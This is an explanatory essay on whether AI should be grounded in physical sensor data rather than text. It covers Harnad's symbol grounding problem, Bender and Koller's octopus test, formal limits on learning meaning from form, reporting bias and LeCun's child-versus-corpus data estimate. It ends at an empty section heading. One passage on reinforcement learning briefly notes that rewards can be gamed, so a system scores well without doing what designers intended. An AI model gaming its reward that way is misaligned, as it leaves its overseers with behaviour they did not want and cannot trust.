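# Grounding AI in physical sensor data instead of text: the case for capability and for safety

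## What grounding means, and what today's models are trained on

In AI, grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things in the world that they stand for. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting written text, so they know the world mainly through what people have written about it. Some researchers want to replace or supplement that text with sensor data, which instruments such as cameras, microphones and force sensors record before anyone describes it in words. On capability, they argue that AI will not master the physical world, and may not get much further in general, unless it learns from such data and from its own actions. On safety, they argue that a system that learns from measurements would be more truthful and harder to mislead than one that learns from people's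 words and approval. Critics expect this approach to weaken oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and why, and to correct or stop it.

The kind of record matters a great deal. For example, suppose Anna accidentally pushes a glass off a kitchen table and it breaks on the floor.

The sentence "Anna pushed the glass off the table and it broke" records who acted and what followed, and "pushed" assigns her a responsibility that "the glass fell" would not. A second sentence could add that the glass was a wedding present, which no instrument would register. Neither sentence gives the weight of the glass, the height of the table, the hardness of the floor or the places where the pieces landed. Readers estimate these from their own experience. For this reason, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe language as lossy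 compression. The word "car" takes up a few bytes and a photograph of a car a few hundred thousand, but the word is enough only when speaker and listener already associate it with the same content.

A photograph taken as the glass leaves the edge records the glass's shape and colour and the position of Anna's hand. It doesn't show what happened before or after, so the same picture could also show her catching the glass. No part of the picture is labelled "glass" either.

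Video with sound adds order and timing. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, which is about a dozen frames for an ordinary camera, and the sound of the crash carries information about the material and the floor. The video still doesn't record the force of the push. It also can't show whether a gentler push would have left the glass standing, because it records only what happened.

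If a robot pushes the glass, its log contains the command that started the movement and, many times a second, the position of each joint and the force at the fingertip. The force rises until it overcomes friction, then drops as the glass slides. The log therefore includes both cause and effect, and the robot can push a second glass less hard and compare the results. But the log has no word for the glass, no information about who owns it or why breaking it matters and, unless a camera was also running, no record of the pieces.

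### How models learn from such records

A text-trained model gets all or most of its knowledge from predicting written text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure. Software splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The network uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token, for example after "Anna pushed the glass off the table and it". Training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numerical settings, to make that token more probable in that context. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. If that token is "broke", the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability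 of 0.01.

After a very large number of such corrections, tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that are close together. A pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for its input in this way is called a representation. Multimodal models, which learn from more than one kind of data, can place pictures and words in the same space. One method trains the network to predict whether an image and a caption belong together, which places a photograph of a glass near the word "glass".

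Reinforcement learning uses a different signal, a number called the reward that scores each answer or movement the system produces. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. When developers use human feedback, the reward reflects people's judgements of which answers are better. A grounded reward instead measures what the action led to, such as whether the glass reached the cupboard in one piece. Both kinds of reward can be gamed, which means the system scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning also shapes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out in words before it answers. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes reinforcement learning as the way the company trains its models to reason.

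The term "world model" has two uses. In robotics and reinforcement learning, it usually means a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, most often given an action. Given an image of the glass near the edge and a planned push, it should predict that the glass will fall. Some world models predict pixels, while a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of the missing or future input. Philosophers tend to mean something weaker. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, holds that a language model has a world model if its internal representations are structurally similar to parts of the world. One of his examples is research that recovered the structure of human colour perception from models that had never received a colour image. A network could have much of this structure and still predict poorly where the glass will land. From here on, "world model"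 means the predictive kind.

### Harnad's dictionary

The worry about text is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a program could have meaning in themselves, not just to the people who read them. He was writing about rule-based AI, in which a program manipulates symbols purely by their shape. A typical example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968. It could carry out typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a virtual world of blocks, but only because Winograd had defined in advance what "red" and "block" corresponded to.

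Harnad illustrates the problem with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown characters, never to what any of them mean. This is very difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though decipherers of ancient scripts succeed at something close to it by drawing on their first language and a lifetime of experience. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone who has no language at all, and he considered a purely symbolic program to be in that position.

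Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system would first need what he called iconic representations, analog copies of what reaches its sensors, which are enough to tell two glasses apart. It would also need categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish glasses from anything they might be confused with. Names attach to these categories, and new words can then be defined using those names. For example, a learner who can pick out glasses and stems could learn "goblet" from a definition. Harnad proposed neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features.

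Harnad's argument demands more than giving AI a camera, though people sometimes cite it as if that were enough. He wrote that an iconic representation no more means its object than the image in a camera does, and he criticised the idea that one could finish a symbol system first and connect the senses afterwards. In his account, a system needs a history of interaction through which it learns to sort things correctly. Today's systems are neural networks of the general type he favoured, but that does not help if they receive only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that a model which relates vectors only to other vectors seems stuck on the same merry-go-round as one which relates symbols to symbols. Whether the patterns in text can nevertheless provide grounding is a separate dispute.

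### Perceptual, causal and social grounding

Harnad's remedy is perceptual, but researchers now use "grounding" for other connections too. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five kinds, and Lyre counts three. For the argument about sensor data, it is enough to distinguish perceptual, causal and social grounding.

Perceptual grounding links a word to sensory patterns within the same system. For example, it links "glass" to the look of a rim, the clink, and the resistance at the fingertip. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this sensorimotor grounding and point out that it ties one internal representation to another. Something further has to tie the sensory pattern to actual glasses, since a network could learn to associate the word perfectly with computer-generated pictures of glasses that never existed.

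Causal grounding means that a system's states carry reliable information about the world because events in the world produce them. Text can provide this indirectly. For example, a glass breaks, and Anna sees it and writes a sentence that ends up in the training data. Lyre calls this indirect causal grounding and thinks it is enough for an elementary understanding of language. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, examine much the same chain and conclude that language models get around Harnad's problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. The two papers disagree much more about what the chain achieves than about how it works.

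Lyre also uses a thought experiment about a man called Papageno to show that direct contact comes in degrees. Papageno grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls but no pictures, which is roughly the situation of a text-trained model. A second Papageno also gets images and video, which someone could in principle have faked. A third perceives the world directly but cannot move, and a fourth has a working body. The four records of the glass follow a similar progression. Even the last record can be wrong, because a force sensor can drift or break and someone can tamper with it. But when the robot pushes the glass itself, its record doesn't depend on a person to describe the event and choose what to mention.

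Social grounding means using words as a community uses them and being open to its corrections. Lyre credits language models with a weak form of it, which grows as people make them regular partners in conversation. Cognitive scientists define grounding more exactly, as the process by which two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021, *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*). If Anna asks for "the glass" and there are two on the table, her listener can ask "the blue one?" to establish which she means.

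A system can have some of these connections without the others. A thermostat has causal grounding for temperature alone and no social grounding. A robot arm that learned to push objects without language has perceptual and causal grounding, but it cannot discuss what it pushed. A chatbot can ask Anna which glass she means without ever having received a signal from a glass. A claim that AI "lacks grounding" is therefore hard to assess until its author specifies the kind. The case for sensor data is mostly a case for perceptual and causal grounding.

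### Bodies, tools and retrieved documents

Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. It is one way to get grounding, and arguments for robotics often combine the two, but a weather station has reliable causal contact with the air without acting on anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that neither a body nor extra kinds of data is necessary or sufficient for a representation to refer to something in the world.

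In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent system needs grounding but not a body. They use "embodiment" only for presence in physical space, and define an agent as something that receives signals and acts in ways that change the signals it receives next. A program that edits files, runs code and browses the web meets this definition. When it runs faulty code, the computer returns an error message regardless of what anyone has written about that code, and Ma and Narayanan count this as grounding. The error message is real feedback about software, but it contains no information about friction or broken glass. Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body, though they deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a digital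 environment as rich as the physical world is so hard to build.

Software companies use "grounding" in another sense, calling a chatbot's answer grounded when the system has retrieved documents and tied the answer to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this epistemic grounding. Chandu and colleagues found that language researchers apply "grounding" to almost any link between text and other data. Tying answers to retrieved documents can make them easier to check. But a chatbot that looks up the breakage rate of wine glasses in a supplier's report has connected one text to another, and its link to the actual glasses is only as good as the report's.

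### What the leading models learn from

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) introduced the form for these summaries, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also says that the model outputs text and that audiovisual material was "used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations". Elsewhere it says the audio and video were represented this way "in part", which leaves open how much raw sound and footage was used. This matters for grounding because if a video of the falling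 glass enters training only as the caption "a glass shatters on a kitchen floor", the model is still learning about the event from text.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, gives the same top brackets for text and images and marks video and audio as "Not applicable". The images include photographs, computer graphics, and web pages that alternate pictures and text. Some of the synthetic data came from speech-to-text models, so sound contributed indirectly, as transcripts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the widest range of media of the three. It describes a natively multimodal model trained first on web documents, code, images, audio and video, and then on instruction, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data.

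Feedback from tools is harder to trace. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI mentions data that experienced professionals created to represent real knowledge work. Neither summary gives the share of training in which a program's output rather than a person's preference determined the reward.

The forms also don't show how much of a model's learning came from pictures, because every developer with more than 10 trillion tokens and a billion images ticks the same box. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the summaries, complains that they are vague and leave out information. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* index gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. AIAL could find no summary for 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need one, including four in Google's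 Gemini Robotics line.

Those robotics models come closest to using data like the robot's log of its own push. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), the system takes in text, images and numerical readings of the robot's own body, and outputs movements as numbers. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Yet it too builds on a general model from Google's Gemma family. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) presents as a model for physical reasoning, builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and answers in text.

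"Text-trained" is therefore a matter of degree. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts training on some images and some feedback, and nearly every robot model draws heavily on text. Participants disagree about how much a system should learn from recordings that nobody has put into words, and how much from actions whose results it has measured itself.

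## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

The case for sensor data would be strongest if no amount of text could teach a system what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that this is so. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Speakers choose a form in order to convey something, which Bender and Koller call the communicative intent. Meaning is the relation that pairs forms with the intents they can express, and understanding a sentence is working back from the form to the intent. The argument then runs:

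1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, does not contain enough information to recover the connection.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion applies to any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its size or design, but not to systems that also learn from photographs or from human labels indicating that one sentence follows from another. This limits what we can conclude from the argument about today's leading chatbots, whose training includes images and goes beyond predicting text.

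### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

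The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it worked. The octopus can't try the instructions because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar messages, and A may well accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

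Bender and Koller conclude that A supplied the meaning. People who write English usually intend something by it, so A read an intent into the replies. Bender and Koller also conclude that imitation will fail once a reply has to fit a new situation in the physical world.

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, the philosopher John Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rulebooks, so well that outsiders don't notice. Searle assumes the answers could be perfect and argues that they still would not prove understanding. Bender and Koller claim that the answers would not be perfect, because a system that learned only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

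Escaping from a bear also takes creative thinking, so the octopus could fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. Bender and Koller therefore add narrower cases. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but without any program's inputs or outputs. It then has to run a program. In another, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but say they are meant to be, because the unfairness exposes what the training data lacks.

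### What a learner can recover from equalities

The Java case has a well-known weakness. Programmers write unit tests, short checks such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which they mostly expect to pass, so a large collection of code contains a lot of information about what code does. Bender and Koller accept this but reply that a developer would have to build the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding.

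Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the dispute into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their idealized learner can make any finite number of queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and every answer it receives is correct. It then stores a representation *r*(*e*) for each expression *e*. A second program, which can't make queries, receives *r*(*e*), *r*(*f*) and a context, and must decide whether *e* and *f* have the same value there. If it is right for every pair of expressions in every context, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

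This is always possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. The learner tries possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the expression, then stores that string's position. For example, in a language of sums written with the symbols +, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the list of strings begins with those five symbols in that order and continues with longer strings.

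| Expression | First equal string | Stored position |
|---|---|---|
| 1+2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2+2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1+3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

The second program only has to compare positions. It correctly classifies 2+2 and 1+3 as equal, and 1+2 as equal to neither. The search always ends, because every expression appears somewhere in the list and equals itself.

But the stored 5 is only a label. If the plus sign came last in the order, the label for 2+2 would be 4. The learner has found out which expressions share a value, but not what that value is. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the link to real objects, a text-only system lacks it by definition. Their result concerns the further claim that such a system could not even imitate understanding.

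The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context, as the value of `x` does in most programs. Merrill and colleagues show this with a family of small languages. Each language has a constant M, either a whole number or infinity, which the learner doesn't know. The programs differ only in a number *n*, and the expression `leq()` is true when *n* is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` has the same value as `True` for *n* = 1, 10 and 100, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite or 101. The learner stores the same representations in both cases, even though the value of `leq()` differs between them at *n* = 101. Asking more questions doesn't help, because any finite set of answers will also fit some larger finite M.

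The standard is very strict, since one error in one context counts as failure. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. The proof also depends more on the evidence being finite than on its being text. A learner that used a camera to watch the programs run for 1, 10 and 100 would be equally unable to find M. Sensors would help only if they revealed M, so the result supports sensor data only where an instrument can measure something that the text leaves undetermined.

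Real networks show the difference that the theory suggests. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes models trained only on expressions from an artificial logic language. The models could consistently compare and evaluate expressions when the language was strongly transparent. Removing only that property substantially reduced their performance.

Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code, but their proofs don't cover it. One difficulty is that a text collection has many authors who believe different things. Suppose that in one collection, two authors both think two sentences are false. In another, the first author still thinks both are false, but the second believes only one of them is. In both collections, at least one author gives the two sentences the same truth value. A learner that can ask only whether some author does this can't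 tell the collections apart, no matter how many questions it asks.

### Does meaning require reference?

Premise 1 defines meaning as a connection to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. "Justice" refers to no object. "Postage stamp" does, but people would still recognise a country's stamps as stamps if they were made of clear glass, larger than a house, or purely electronic. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The word's meaning therefore comes mostly from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", which philosophers call its conceptual role, and a model can learn these relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of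 that role. On their view, "coconut" can mean something to the octopus even though it doesn't know what a coconut looks like, just as "water" meant something to people before they knew that water is H₂O.

These examples do less damage to Bender and Koller's argument than they first appear to, because communicative intents can be about bank accounts, file systems or imaginary worlds, so their definition has room for "justice" too. A more serious problem is that a set of relations doesn't determine what is being related. For example, if a row of glasses gets both heavier and more expensive from left to right, a learner can't tell from the order alone whether it represents weight or price. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that structural matches are too easy to find for a match alone to make a representation refer to anything. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the right relations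 can determine reference, but something has to fix what at least a few of the terms refer to first.

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), even philosophers who define meaning by conceptual role traditionally require sensitivity to what follows from a statement and to how words combine, in addition to similarity between words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that theories based on inference still require some interaction with the world, such as pointing at a cat and saying "this is a cat".

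Piantadosi and Hill accept that the senses would help, and they think acting in an environment like ours may give machines the richest and most human-like understanding. They disagree with Bender and Koller about whether a system has any meaning before it can sense or act.

### Can a text-trained model refer to anything?

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters and argue that language models can achieve it. They start from theories developed for animals, in which an internal state represents something when it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning preserved it for that reason. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. Similarly, a brain cell can have the function of detecting edges, and it misrepresents when it fires with no edge present.

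In their view, an indirect chain satisfies the information condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community in which his name has a history of use, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference.

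The condition about history is harder to meet, because success in next-token prediction depends only on matching other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that developers train chatbots further on people's rankings of answers, usually with truthfulness among the criteria. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training should preserve internal states that carry information about the world. If so, premise 2 is false of nearly every chatbot in use, since the rankings add something that the text didn't contain. More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may come to track the pieces because this improves its predictions.

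The argument from rankings has a gap, because raters can only reward what seems true to them, so the training might preserve states that track the raters' beliefs instead of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state can have the function of being accurate and still often be wrong. That explains how errors are possible, but it doesn't settle whether the state's function is to be accurate about the world or about what raters believe.

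The same two conditions explain why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider images and bodies neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A network that receives pixels may learn only patterns in pixels. If engineers attach a language model to a robot whose movements another program controls, the model's words gain no new connection to the world. In their 2026 restatement, they find vision-language-action models more interesting, because training preserves some of these models' internal states for helping the robot succeed. On this view, sensor data has a more limited role than its advocates often claim, and the most important requirement is that events in the world decide whether the system did well.

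Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with that connection to the world but can't create it. If this is right, adding cameras to a chatbot wouldn't ground it either, so the view counts against text-trained models without supporting sensor-trained ones.

### How much of the world does text carry?

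Premise 3 is that form contains too little information, however much of it there is. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that works out what produced the messages doesn't need to memorise them. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the human concepts that produced a text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions. This makes it risky to judge by reasoning alone what text can't reveal, though it doesn't establish how much text does reveal.

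Coelho Mollo and Millière add that form and meaning are less separate than Bender and Koller assume. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened, and words for things that belong together tend to occur together.

Floridi and colleagues agree that text conveys a great deal, but they think all of it is borrowed from people, who also experience the world directly. They call a claim a hallucination if a well-informed person in the user's situation could not have drawn it from reliable content. Suppose Anna asks whether she can put "the glass dish" in the oven. She can look at the dish, but the model receives only her question, which someone with a heat-resistant dish and someone with a decorative one could both type. The model can therefore safely assert only what holds for both dishes.

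Floridi and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are intrinsic to language models. But the oven example doesn't show that the model fails to grasp "glass", because Anna could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence. Their standard also compares answers with human sources rather than with the world, so a false answer can pass if those sources are wrong about glass dishes.

Xie and Alanwar try to specify what text leaves out. They compare a word to an index into a codebook, a lookup table that a community shares. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, such as which entries are similar and how they combine, but each person's senses supply the perceptual content of the entries, such as what red looks like. A model trained on text has to infer an entry's content from its neighbours. They compare this to people born blind, whose knowledge of animals' appearance matches sighted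 people's on most dimensions but differs on colour.

The success of people born blind shows that language can convey much of what a missing sense would have supplied, but not that text alone would be enough, because they still have touch, hearing and a body. Xie and Alanwar also cite evidence that 100 people have between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", usually without realising it. These people can still talk to each other about penguins, so ordinary conversation evidently works despite large differences in content. Missing content should matter most in tasks that depend on perceptual detail.

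### Which disagreements predict different behaviour?

In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Two of them could have disagreed about this while expecting the same model to produce the same outputs. A model's correct paragraph about uranium is correct whether the word "uranium" refers by itself or only through its readers. Searle designed his question to be independent of behaviour. Cojocariu's objection is also largely independent of it, as is the choice between defining "meaning" as reference or as conceptual role.

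Bender and Koller made predictions about how models would behave. In December 2019, they gave the text-trained model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue them five times. It never produced eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. They also tried the bear emergency, and one continuation recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. The arithmetic prediction was wrong. By 2022, Piantadosi and Hill pointed to models trained on text that solved complex quantitative problems.

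Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Ma and Narayanan conclude that predicting language doesn't require grounding, because language models pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because chatbots usually also learn from human ratings, which Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover.

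Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show how a claim about behaviour can turn into one about definitions. Some models learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller concede that if these models became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it would then mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can always respond this way, no success at translation could be evidence against their conclusion.

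Other parts of the dispute can still be tested. If text conveys most of the relations among concepts, a text-trained model that is given a camera should need only a few labelled examples to connect its words to images. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments with colour words that offer some support for this. If text conveys little, the model should need almost as many examples as one trained without text. If the codebook account is right, a text-trained model should judge similarity well but make more mistakes about perceptual detail. Work by Merrill and colleagues suggests looking for errors where the right answer depends on something the text never states, such as the weight of Anna's glass.

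## What text leaves out of the physical world

People could write down the weight of Anna's glass, but they rarely have a reason to. Advocates of sensor data argue that text often leaves out such physical details because writers omit the obvious, some skills are hard to describe, and the senses provide far more data than language does.

### Writers omit the obvious

People mostly write about what is surprising or important and leave out what readers already know. How often something appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how often it happens, a mismatch that Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call reporting bias. They took these counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

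| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Anyone who used mentions in the text to estimate how often things happen would conclude that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. The text also mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, but in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles.

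Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Where most pencils are yellow, people mention the color of a blue pencil but seldom that of a yellow one.

Colour makes the bias easy to measure. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. They asked online workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with text. Text mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour. Those objects, such as carrots, had a colour word in front of them in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars. The text-trained models of the time, such as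 GPT-2, matched the colours in text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Models that had also learned from images did better, but still showed some of the bias.

The main objection is that a learner doesn't have to treat how often text mentions something as a measure of how common it is. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. Gordon and Van Durme suggest collecting such sentences for this reason. A network that predicts the next word has to learn when "but" is appropriate, so it can learn the expectation even if nobody states it. The colour results offer a little support. For objects with one typical colour, the model RoBERTa's colour rankings matched people's slightly better than the raw book counts did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.42). However, Paik and colleagues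 used whichever prompt worked best for each object, which makes the model look better than it otherwise would.

Pictures have a similar problem, because people also choose what to photograph and film. Paik and colleagues tried to get the true colours of objects from an image search. They gave up because lighting varied and software couldn't reliably separate objects from their backgrounds, so people would have had to check the results anyway. A camera that runs all day in Anna's kitchen avoids the selection that affects a collection of internet videos.

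Reporting bias thus makes physical knowledge harder to extract from text, but doesn't prove that it is missing. The facts most likely to be missing are those that children learn before they can talk. Gordon and Van Durme list several, including that an object can't be in two places at once and that you can't grab something out of reach. Even these now appear in print, if only because researchers list them as examples of facts people don't write down. Current models would have to be tested to find out how many such gaps remain.

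### Skills that resist description

The instructions for tying a bowline, a common sailing knot, are to make a small loop, pass the end up through it, take it around the back of the rope and bring it down through the loop again. They leave out how tightly to hold the loop and how it feels when it is about to slip. Even someone who ties the knot well may not be able to put this knowledge, which philosophers call tacit, into words.

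Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks most human knowledge is non-verbal. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, which builds world models, so he has a commercial stake in the argument. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gave the example of travelling from his New York office to Paris. A language model can divide the trip into going to the airport and catching a plane, then divide the first part into taking the lift and hailing a taxi. Dividing it further eventually leads to standing up from the chair, which consists of muscle commands that change from one millisecond to the next. LeCun argued that nobody can put these commands into words, so a system needs experience of the physical world to learn them.

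But physical details that are hard to describe in words may be easy to record as numbers. The robot's log from the kitchen contains joint positions and forces, and a network can learn to predict those much as it predicts text. However, people have never recorded most of their own movements this way, and the right numbers depend on the body. A grip that suits Anna's hand could crush the glass if a metal gripper copied it.

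Video leaves out much of the same information. It shows a knot tightening but not the tension in the rope. Tacit skill is therefore a good reason to let robots learn from their own movements, but a weaker reason to train a model on video. This argument also applies little to work that doesn't need a body. According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun accepts that language models work well for programming and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists of manipulating symbols.

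### LeCun's calculation

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model with a small child. The current version, which LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, presented at Brown University, goes as follows:

1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about 1 byte a second. Together they carry 2 megabytes a second.
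3. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.
4. A large language model typically trains on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it.

By these figures, four years of seeing provide slightly more data than nearly all the text a model learns from. LeCun concludes that human-level AI requires data from the real world.

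The ratio has changed a great deal. Two years earlier, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, assumed 10 bytes a second for each fibre and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, and said that the child had seen 50 times more data. Since then he has cut his estimate for the nerve tenfold and more than quadrupled his figure for the corpus. His conclusion stayed the same, so it can't depend much on the exact ratio.

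Neuroscientists' estimates vary even more, depending on where they measure. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that one optic nerve can carry at most about 100 megabits a second, which would support LeCun's older figure. *The restless brain* puts the retina's output at a million bits a second, of which 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

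Zheng and Meister also estimate that people use about 10 bits of information a second when they act. An expert typist, for example, produces two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 bits a second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects.

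Repeating LeCun's multiplication with each of these rates gives very different totals:

| What the rate measures | Bytes per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum capacity of both optic nerves | 25,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| LeCun's current assumption | 2,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Flow out of the retina, low estimate | 125,000 | 7 × 10¹² bytes |
| Flow into the visual cortex | 1,250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes |
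| Information used in behaviour | 1.25 | 7 × 10⁷ bytes |

The last total is about 72 megabytes. A fair comparison has to reduce the text to its information content too. At 1 bit per character, LeCun's corpus contains about 1.1 × 10¹³ bytes of information, which is still around 150,000 times the child's total, so the comparison now strongly favours text.

That result is no more reliable than LeCun's, because 10 bits a second doesn't measure what a child learns. The figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone hits but not how hard, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the finding for conscious tasks but objected that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

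Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds very little. They cite experiments on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges whose angles spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly reorganised to match. Even if they adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the angle of edges is one of the simplest things to learn from seeing, so we can't use this example to estimate how much a child learns from watching cups tip over and doors swing shut.

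### Is redundancy waste?

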